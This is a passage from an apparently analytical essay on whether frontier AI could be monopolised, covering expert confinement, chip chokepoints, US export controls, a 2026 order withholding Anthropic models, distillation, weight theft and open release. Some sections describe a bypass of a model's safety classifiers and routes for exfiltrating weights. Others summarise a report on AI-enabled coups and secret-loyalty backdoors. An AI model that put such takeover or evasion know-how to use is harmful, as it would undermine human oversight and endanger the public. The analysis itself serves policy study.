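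Excluding an expert can backfire, as it did in the earlier case of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 American officials accused him of communist ties and revoked his security clearance. They kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would become outdated, before letting him go to China, where he led the missile program. Letting Qian continue his work in California would have kept more of his knowledge from China.

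### How many people matter

Confinement is more practical when only a few people have the necessary skills. Recruiters and others involved in hiring for AI companies told journalists in 2025 that between a few dozen and about a thousand researchers could make major advances in large language models. The range is wide because these are impressions of whom companies most want to hire, and nobody has tested who else could do the work. But OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 alone lists about 280 authors, and Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000, though many of them did work that other engineers could have done.

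Companies have behaved as if few people have the skills they need. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Employees who accept such offers take their knowledge to a rival in the same country. Non-compete contracts do little to prevent this in California, where courts generally refuse to enforce them.

Even if few people have the necessary skills today, a challenger might still train its own experts. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent*, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston (2025) traced the careers of about 200 researchers credited on the Chinese company's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. American visa rules could have affected that quarter, but not the majority who had stayed in China. A holder could therefore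 confine all its own experts and still face competition from researchers who did not need contact with them.

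## Controlling chips and chip factories

The argument for a permanent monopoly depends on inputs that are few enough to control, and chips are the best candidate. DeepSeek, for example, could train its own experts but could not make its own chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip from the American company Nvidia.

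### What makes a step a chokepoint

A step in chipmaking is a chokepoint only if it has few suppliers, buyers have no close substitute, and a new supplier would need years to replace the existing ones. That replacement time limits how long whoever controls the step can deny the product to a determined buyer.

Akimitsu measures the number and size of suppliers with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of their percentage shares. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and one with ten equal suppliers scores 1,000. Three companies with shares of 57, 22 and 21 per cent, roughly the split in the market for the fast memory that AI chips use, give a score of 4,174. Dividing 10,000 by that score gives 2.4, so the market is as concentrated as one with 2.4 equal suppliers. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

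The index does not measure how hard a supplier is to replace. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, scores 9,804 because China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary supply. But gallium is a by-product of common aluminium ores, and other countries used to recover it and could do so again. The most advanced lithography machines have a similar score, about 10,000, but their only maker, the Dutch company ASML, spent about two decades developing them.

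Whoever controls a chokepoint can do more harm by cutting off supply than by raising the price. If gallium made up 0.1 per cent of a chip's cost, doubling its price would make the chip only about 0.1 per cent more expensive. A chipmaker could easily pay that, but could not make the chip without gallium.

### How companies make an AI chip

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia use specialised software to lay out billions of tiny switches, called transistors. A factory then builds the circuit in layers on a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto the wafer, and other machines etch the pattern and add material. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Nvidia has no factories and relies mainly on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make its chips.

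Other factories stack memory chips into high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Advanced packaging joins the memory to the processor. Data-centre operators then connect thousands of the finished chips to work as one large computer.

| Step | Largest suppliers' share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Top three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
| Silicon wafers | Top five firms, 90% | Not given |
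| EUV lithography machines | ASML, 100% | About 10,000 |
| All chip-factory equipment | Top five firms, 70% | Not given |
| Fabrication of the most advanced processors | Taiwan, 92% | Not given |
| High-bandwidth memory | Top firm, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| Finished AI chips | One firm, 86% | Not given |
| Cloud data centres | Top three firms, 63% | 1,410 |

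Akimitsu presents these as 2025 market figures, as they stood in July 2026. The Taiwan figure comes from research published in 2021, before TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona, so it may now be too high.

The number of governments matters more for technology denial than the number of firms. The three makers of high-bandwidth memory are all in South Korea or the United States. But no single country has the whole chip supply chain, so the United States needs cooperation from at least the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

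### CoCom, the Cold War export committee

The United States and its allies jointly restricted exports under an earlier system, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which operated in Paris from 1950 to 1994. Its members were most of NATO, Japan and eventually Australia. They agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear goods and civilian goods with military uses to withhold from communist countries. Any member could veto an exception, but CoCom was not based on a treaty and could not punish anyone. Each government enforced the lists under its own laws.

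The members often disagreed. Western European governments wanted more trade with the East and won a large cut in the lists in 1954. In 1957 Britain abandoned the stricter rules that applied to China. The machines that made Soviet submarines quieter came from companies in two member countries, Toshiba Machine in Japan and Kongsberg in Norway. Toshiba Machine had told Japanese officials that it was exporting simpler equipment. The US Congress later banned imports from both companies for three years.

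Soviet planners decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's computers, and Soviet agents obtained Western chips and chipmaking equipment. Soviet chipmakers still stayed years behind, because by the time they could copy a product, Western companies had usually moved on to a newer one. CoCom's export controls don't fully explain the lag. Central planning also gave Soviet factories little reason to improve, and they had no mass consumer market to pay for better equipment.

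CoCom's record suggests that allies can maintain a partial embargo for decades, and that doing so can help keep a weak competitor behind. China is a much stronger competitor and has far more trade to withhold. It accounts for about 20 per cent of ASML's sales, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026).

### American controls from 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The rule covered chips that combined high processing performance with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections. A year later, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection speed test, so the restrictions covered both chips. Nvidia then designed a much weaker chip for China, the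 H20.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its export controls on chipmaking equipment and extended them to high-bandwidth memory. China banned gallium exports to the United States the next day. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. According to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, the rule allowed large clusters of chips to go to destinations that accepted security conditions. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

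The Trump administration has tightened and loosened the controls on China. In April 2025 it required licences for Nvidia's H20 chip, which left the company with a multibillion-dollar loss on unsold stock, and that summer it let sales resume. In September it extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they owned at least half of. China replied with much wider controls on rare earths, and both governments suspended their new rules in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) sets out the American suspension, which now runs until 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026).

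In January 2026 the United States began judging applications to sell China the H200 chip case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The H200 has more than six times the H20's rated processing performance. The chips had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

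This time Beijing held up the sales. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found in July that deliveries were still negligible. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of H200-generation products to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, that is 80,000 to 96,000 chips. About 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China but did not explain why.

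### The rule on rented chips

For four years the controls covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet, so a Chinese company could rent restricted chips in another country. To limit where this could happen, officials confirmed in May 2026 that sellers needed a licence to supply the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). But a Chinese company could still rent chips from a data centre that someone else owned.

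The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, also restricts remote access to advanced chips. Exporters need a licence to send these chips to any data centre that they know will provide significant compute to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

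Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for significant compute at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's operations per second by the size in bits of the numbers it handles. An H200 is rated at about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, which is a tiny share of a modern training cluster. Linked data centres count together, so a provider can't avoid the limit by spreading the work over several buildings.

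The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Many American-owned companies there are exempt. The rule gives chip factories fewer ways to show that a customer's design is not a restricted AI chip. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule.

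As of 5 December 2026, Congress was also considering the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. The bill targets immersion lithography machines, an older type than EUV, and EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) notes that it would also restrict support for machines already in China. 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, reports that supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill and pass it before the holidays. The Dutch government rejects the bill as American overreach, and JPMorgan estimates that it could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent. The United States would be using access to its market to impose rules on its allies, whereas CoCom's members could veto one another's exceptions.

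### Smuggled and rented chips

Many restricted chips have reached China despite the controls. SemiAnalysis puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips, measured by the electricity they use. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is 750,000 to a million chips. Estimates of smuggling are uncertain because successful smugglers leave few records, but court cases confirm that some shipments are large. *2028* (2026), by the American AI company Anthropic, cites charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others for diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

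The November rule followed another suspected case. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), a company called Megaspeed reportedly agreed to buy $12 billion of Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. Anthropic also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their leading models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. That was legal, and a border search could not have stopped it, because the chips never entered China.

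Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, got processors from TSMC through intermediaries that ordered them on its behalf and hid the real customer. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that these orders had supplied Huawei with more than two million processor dies, the bare pieces of silicon that go into finished chips. The case shows why the United States now requires factories to check who designed a chip as well as who ordered it.

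### China's own chip industry

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, cannot buy EUV machines. It makes advanced processors for Huawei with immersion machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV. To print the finest details, SMIC exposes the same layer several times, which is slower and causes more defects. In 2023 SMIC used this method to make a phone processor more advanced than many American officials had expected.

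China has made less progress in mass-producing AI chips. Anthropic cites a comparison of company plans in which Huawei's chips provide 4 per cent as much total compute as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei's output may still be growing, since that percentage would halve if Huawei's output grew by half while Nvidia's tripled. China also can't yet make high-bandwidth memory on a large scale, according to Anthropic, so Huawei could be short of memory even if SMIC made more processors.

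Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with help from former ASML engineers. The machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip, and the government hoped to make one by 2028. A factory would then need machines that run reliably day and night, which took ASML many years to achieve.

These production figures do not give China's share of the world's compute, because China also has imported, smuggled and rented chips. In a 2025 sample of large AI clusters, the research institute Epoch AI found that about 75 per cent of the computing performance was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China. The sample covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world total, and secret clusters could change the result. Even an accurate share would be a poor guide to what China could do with one large project, just as the American share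 of the world's uranium was a poor guide to whether the Soviet Union had enough for a bomb.

Reports also conflict about how useful Chinese chips are for training frontier models. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) says DeepSeek reportedly trained its V4 model on Huawei chips. Anthropic, writing the same month, cites government and media reports that DeepSeek's latest model used banned American chips. DeepSeek may have used both kinds of chips.

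### China's controls on minerals

China has its own chokepoints. It processes about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking equipment. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China restricted exports of some rare earths in April 2025 and widened the controls in October. The October rules covered some goods made abroad with even small amounts of Chinese material, much as American rules cover foreign chips made with American technology.

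China suspended the October rules as part of the truce and has extended that suspension to January 2027. It has also suspended its restrictions on gallium and related minerals until 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). JPMorganChase says American dependence on these minerals has made Washington reluctant to retaliate against China. China can therefore use its mineral exports to weaken chip controls, even without making advanced chips itself.

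This leverage may not last as long as ASML's. Akimitsu finds that reserves of the minerals are less concentrated than refining. China mines 69 per cent of rare earths, for example, but processes 90 per cent. Other countries can build refineries, although they need time and may have to subsidise them to compete with Chinese prices.

### Whether controls weaken a rival or build one up

Anthropic argues that chip controls preserve a decisive advantage because compute affects every stage of AI development. A company with more chips can run more experiments, find better algorithms and serve more customers. Anthropic cites a study's estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector. It also notes that Chinese executives complain of a chip shortage. It believes that stopping smuggling, the rental of chips abroad and the copying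 of American models could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

Opponents reply that controls give Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. ASML says a blockade would speed up China's development of its own equipment. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". Lost sales also leave American companies with less money for research. Anthropic, ASML and Nvidia all have an interest in the outcome, since Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers and the other two want to sell to China.

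Jin and colleagues offer more independent evidence that Chinese developers adapted. They tracked how often developers copied language-model software projects to work on them, and compared the periods before and after major American policy announcements. Weekly copying rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among Americans. Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that need less compute. The study does not show that the controls caused these changes, and software copying is weak evidence of whether China can make chips. But more efficient software would reduce the effect of a chip shortage.

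China wanted to stop depending on foreign chips before the United States imposed export controls. It set up its main chip investment fund in 2014, and in 2026 Beijing held back imports of Nvidia's H200 even though Chinese companies wanted the chips. This history weakens the claim that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on Nvidia. But Beijing held back the H200 after three years of American restrictions had made the risks of dependence clear. It might have welcomed the chips if the United States had never restricted sales.

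The effect also depends on which products the holder denies its rival. If it denies chips but sells the equipment to make them, the rival's factories gain customers and can supply them. If it denies the equipment too, those factories can't meet the demand, at least until the rival develops its own equipment. The evidence so far supports a large compute gap in the 2020s, but it doesn't show that the gap would last once China had a working EUV industry. The controls have probably given China more reason to build one.

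### If one holder controlled every factory

Every case so far involves a challenger with its own territory. China can subsidise SMIC for decades, protect Huawei from competition and threaten to withhold minerals. A holder that controlled every chip factory, every equipment maker and the territory where anyone might build new ones would face no challenger able to do these things. It would also not need to persuade allies. That need was the main weakness of CoCom and is a problem for the MATCH Act.

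A domestic group would find it very hard to build a second supply chain in secret. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts from a large network of suppliers, and an advanced factory costs tens of billions of dollars and uses as much electricity as a small city. Engineers who knew how to build these machines and factories would work for the holder or retire, so tacit knowledge would fade outside the holder's factories.

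Challengers could still take existing chips and hide them, but the hidden stock would shrink as chips wore out. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year, about 35 per cent would still work after ten years and about 0.5 per cent after fifty. To replace them, a challenger would have to divert chips from the holder's own factories or data centres, so the main danger would come from the employees, officers and officials with access to those sites.

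Older factories would be harder to control than EUV plants. Hundreds of factories make simpler chips for cars, appliances and industrial machines, and SMIC has shown that a skilled manufacturer can make more advanced chips with older equipment. If AI software kept getting more efficient, a challenger could do more with simpler chips. The holder would then have to control more factories and more ordinary computers, or monitor chips after selling them.

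No government is close to a worldwide monopoly on chips today. The American controls depend on companies in several countries, and China, their target, has its own chip factories. Their short history is therefore weak evidence about how long a worldwide monopoly would last. It is better evidence of how hard one would be to establish, because the holder would first have to take over China's chip industry, shut it down or persuade Beijing to give it up.

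## Withholding frontier AI models

A challenger with enough chips could avoid most of the cost of developing a frontier model by obtaining another developer's. Developers therefore decide how much of each model to release, and in June 2026 the US government began making some of those decisions for them.

### Four degrees of withholding

Most companies that withhold a model's weights still sell access to it. A developer can restrict access further by serving only approved customers, letting only one government use the model, or keeping it for its own staff.

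| Who can use the model | What this hides | What still escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Any paying customer | Weights, code, training methods | Answers that rivals can train on |
| Approved customers | Also the answers, except from those customers | Leaks through customers' staff, reports of what the model can do |
| One government | Also most of the model's commercial uses | Leaks through officials and contractors, visible results of its use |
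| The developer's own staff | Possibly the model's existence | Departing staff, stolen weights, products and research made with the model |

Tighter restrictions on access to a model leave fewer people who could leak something, but they also reduce the income that pays for the next model. They cannot hide a capability once its effects are public, just as secrecy could not hide that an atomic bomb was possible after Hiroshima.

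Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations its strongest model for finding and repairing software flaws, and OpenAI runs an equivalent program for approved customers called Daybreak. Internal use is harder for outsiders to observe. Forethought noted in April 2025 that companies already used new models internally for months before releasing them, and that no rule then required them to tell the public what those models could do.

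### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

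Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts both sides' accounts of what followed in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, said the method could make a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

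On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export without first publishing a rule. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. He cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

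Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

A second letter, on 26 June, let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of named institutions and their foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. The same day, OpenAI said it would limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the administration. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the company objected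 to making this "the long-term default".

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time, though the classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and a large amount of compute to help test them.

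The government could cut off access within hours because every user depended on Anthropic's servers. But the order may not have kept anything important from foreign attackers. Amazon's method had produced one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic found that all eight other models it tested could produce it too, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more than 80 security executives and experts supported its position in an open letter. The test is weak evidence of Mythos 5's full abilities, which Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release.

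After the order ended, the government kept some control over who could use new models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that by July officials were choosing which companies got the latest models, although the White House denied that it approved releases. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes strong demand among companies for "trusted partner" status and confusion about the program.

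### Whether access is an export

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A Commerce regulation also lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The law firm Mayer Brown wrote in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that it knew of no earlier case in which the department had used these grounds to restrict every foreigner in the world.

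The larger doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable's users never see its weights or code. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to remote access, which suggests many members thought the existing law did not cover it.

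The government could argue that access to a model gives away the technology, because a rival can train its own model on the answers (distillation). Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software, which companies distribute in a form that only machines can easily read. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it, but under the rules, showing it to a foreigner in the United States is not an export. Rozenshtein considers the order at least plausible, because export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers might qualify. That argument would more easily justify blocking dangerous answers than blocking all use by foreigners.

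No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government could therefore send another such letter, and the recipient would probably have to shut down a model before challenging the order.

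### Safety and exclusive access

The safety case for restricting Mythos 5 is that a model able to find software flaws faster than people can repair them would help attackers. Giving it to defenders first lets them fix important systems before attackers have anything similar. A company that controls access can also watch for misuse, improve the model's safeguards and cut off users. It loses those options when it publishes the weights, because users can then run the model on their own computers and train it to ignore its safeguards.

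In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry about the people who keep access to frontier models. If everyone had powerful AI, they argue, different groups could hold one another in check. But a few people with much better AI than everyone else could use it to design weapons, break into military systems or plan a takeover. They would need less human help than past coup leaders, so they would have fewer accomplices who might refuse or warn others.

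They expect access to narrow in two ways. Rising costs, government centralisation and AI that speeds up its own development could leave fewer companies at the frontier. Inside those companies, AI could replace the researchers who now need access for their work, while executives or heads of state demand unrestricted use for themselves. Delays before release would also matter more if AI sped up research. If research moved ten times faster, withholding a model for three months would hold back as much progress as withholding it for two and a half years at the old pace.

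The report recommends that companies share their most powerful capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small group has them alone. It also calls for:

- rules against helping with coups, written into both the models' instructions and government contracts
- outside audits for secret loyalties, meaning hidden training that makes a model serve one person
- security that also constrains senior executives
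- military AI from several suppliers, with no individual in command of enough of it to stage a coup

The authors admit that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards. They still expect the safeguards to help, partly because a leader who sees no obvious opportunity to seize power may never try.

Their argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in the skills needed to take power, and they assume that outsiders have nothing comparable. A lead of a few weeks over several competitors would give a plotter much less of an advantage. Access in June was also far from exclusive, since the list included more than 100 institutions. But one official could change the list, and a company that can lose access at any time is a weak check on the official who grants it. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for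 domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the June order as further punishment.

The safety argument justifies keeping dangerous abilities from the public while defenders prepare, but not letting an executive or official use them without supervision. An independent body could receive access to monitor how the holder uses the model. Anthropic and Rozenshtein want a defined legal process for blocking models. A model so dangerous that defenders never catch up is a harder case, because the safety argument would then support withholding it indefinitely.

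### Distillation

To distil a model, known as the teacher, a developer sends it a large set of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model, the student, to produce similar ones. If the teacher's output includes its reasoning, the developer can train the student on that as well.

The answers can be cheap. At a hypothetical price of $25 per million tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies charge), a developer would pay $50,000 for a million answers of 2,000 tokens each. Building a leading system from scratch can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

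Distillation still requires an already capable student model and compute to train it. The student learns mainly the skills that the questions bring out in the teacher. The teacher's answers don't contain its weights or explain how its developer made it, so a company that relies on distillation may not learn how to build the next model. The company also can't start until it has access to the teacher, so it trails by at least as long as the teacher's developer delays release. With further training, the student might then overtake the teacher at some tasks.

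In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which a busy legitimate customer could easily match. To detect this kind of copying, a company has to look for signs of coordination across many accounts.

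Two House committee chairmen opened an investigation in April, partly because of concerns about unauthorised distillation, according to *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Their November report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. It also says that American firms help supply data for training Chinese models. The chairmen recommend that companies share information about such threats and that the government penalise those responsible.

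The number of exchanges is evidence of large-scale copying, but it doesn't measure how much the copied answers improved the Chinese models. Chinese developers have also found ways to train with less compute, and they learn from one another's published work. Distillation probably helped them, though nobody outside these companies can say how much.

To limit distillation, American companies can ban suspicious accounts, check customers' identities, hide their models' reasoning and use contracts to forbid copying. They could prevent more of it by serving only approved customers, but they would lose most of their market.

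### Stolen weights

A thief who copied a model's weights would have the whole model, including abilities that the developer never offered to customers. Running it would take far fewer chips than the developer used to train it. The developer could not switch the copy off, and the thief could remove its safeguards and pass it to others.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A connection of one gigabit per second could send it in a little over two hours. If the developer limited all outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the transfer would take more than nine days, giving security staff much longer to notice it.

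Besides limiting outgoing data, the developer has to restrict which people and programs can read the weights, encrypt them when they are not in use, protect the hardware that runs them, and guard against bribed or coerced employees. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, identified 38 kinds of attack that could expose weights. It judged that companies could not yet withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

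Such security conflicts with other goals. A company needs many people to work with a model to improve it, and has to run copies in many data centres to sell access. Rozenshtein notes that applying export controls to weights could shut out foreign employees whom American companies need, including some who could fix the safeguards that worried the government. Security that only senior executives can bypass would also increase the danger Davidson and his colleagues describe.

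Theft would end the monopoly on the stolen model at once, but the holder could regain a lead with its next one. A thief with few chips could run fewer copies than the holder and might not be able to train a successor. To keep up, the thief would have to steal again or learn to develop models itself.

### Open release as a counter-strategy

A company that is behind can undermine a leader's monopoly by giving its own models away. The company loses some sales but attracts users and makes it harder for the leader to charge high prices. Open release also suits a company short of chips, because users run the model on their own hardware. Airbnb, for example, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, so serving Airbnb's customers uses none of Alibaba's chips.

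*Two Loops* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones, whose developers also release the code and training data. The commission, which advises Congress, found that open sharing keeps China near the frontier despite its limited compute, according to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*. It also found that using AI in factories, logistics and robots gives Chinese developers data to improve it. This fits Chan's (2026) testimony to a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work.

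Fedasiuk (2026) says in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* that Chinese models' share of global AI workloads grew from 1 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent by the end of 2025.

The House report of 20 November 2026 describes open release as a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and money, to make other countries dependent. It examines Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, owner of the coding tool Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives some of its figures. Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at least $5,000 each, and estimated that replacing one model could take six months. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers anything, so sales figures are a poor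 measure of how widely American firms use these models.

Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairmen compare the trend to the spread through American telephone networks of cheap Huawei equipment, which later cost billions of dollars to remove. A downloaded model creates a weaker form of dependence, because its developer cannot stop anyone from running it, but the developer can refuse to release the next version. The report also warns that Chinese models may have security problems that ordinary tests miss. The chairmen want American developers to offer competitive downloadable models. That would reduce dependence on China, but it would also put more American AI beyond the control of the companies and the government.

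Open release is a serious problem for anyone seeking a permanent monopoly, because a single developer can give a capability to everyone. If five independent companies have the same capability and each has a 10 per cent chance of releasing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 41 per cent. A monopolist would have to keep all of them from reaching the frontier or persuade each to keep its weights private.

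Companies may withhold their best models for commercial reasons. Alibaba built its reputation on open models but did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its flagship in September 2025. The House report says that China's open-weight strategy has entered a "monetization phase". A company that has caught up can charge for its best model and has less reason to give it away, so free models may increasingly come from companies further behind.

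## Patents, trade secrets, standards and contracts as means of exclusion

Keeping model weights secret does not stop another developer from independently building a similar model. To stop that developer, a company needs either a legal right it can enforce against them or control of something they depend on. Patents, trade secrets, standards and contracts all give companies some such power.

### How each instrument excludes

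A patent lets its owner sue anyone who makes, uses or sells the invention, even someone who invented it independently. In return, the owner must publish how the invention works, and the patent expires, now usually 20 years after the application. Bottomley (2016), in *The British Patent System during the Industrial Revolution, 1700-1852*, writes that by the 1780s people already saw an English patent as a contract between the inventor and the public. A patent is valid only in the country that grants it.

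A trade secret has no expiry date, and its owner does not publish it. The law punishes people who steal or betray the secret, but in the United States a competitor may lawfully discover it through research or by taking a product apart. Once the secret is public, the owner cannot make it secret again.

A technical standard lets products from different makers work together. Whoever controls a popular standard can shut out rivals by keeping their products from working with what customers already own. Rivals can respond by imitating the standard. In the early 1980s Compaq built computers that ran software written for IBM's personal computer. Some Compaq engineers studied IBM's built-in code and described what it did, and others who had never seen the code wrote a replacement. IBM soon lost control of the standard it had created.

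A contract can cover things that patents and trade secrets do not. For example, a supplier can promise to sell to only one customer, or a customer can promise not to copy a product. But a contract binds only those who agree to it.

### Watt's steam-engine patent

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines but wasted coal, because each stroke heated the cylinder and then cooled it. In 1769 James Watt patented a separate condenser, which cooled the steam in another vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. English patents normally lasted 14 years, but in 1775, with the help of his rich and well-connected partner Matthew Boulton, Watt persuaded Parliament to extend his until 1800.

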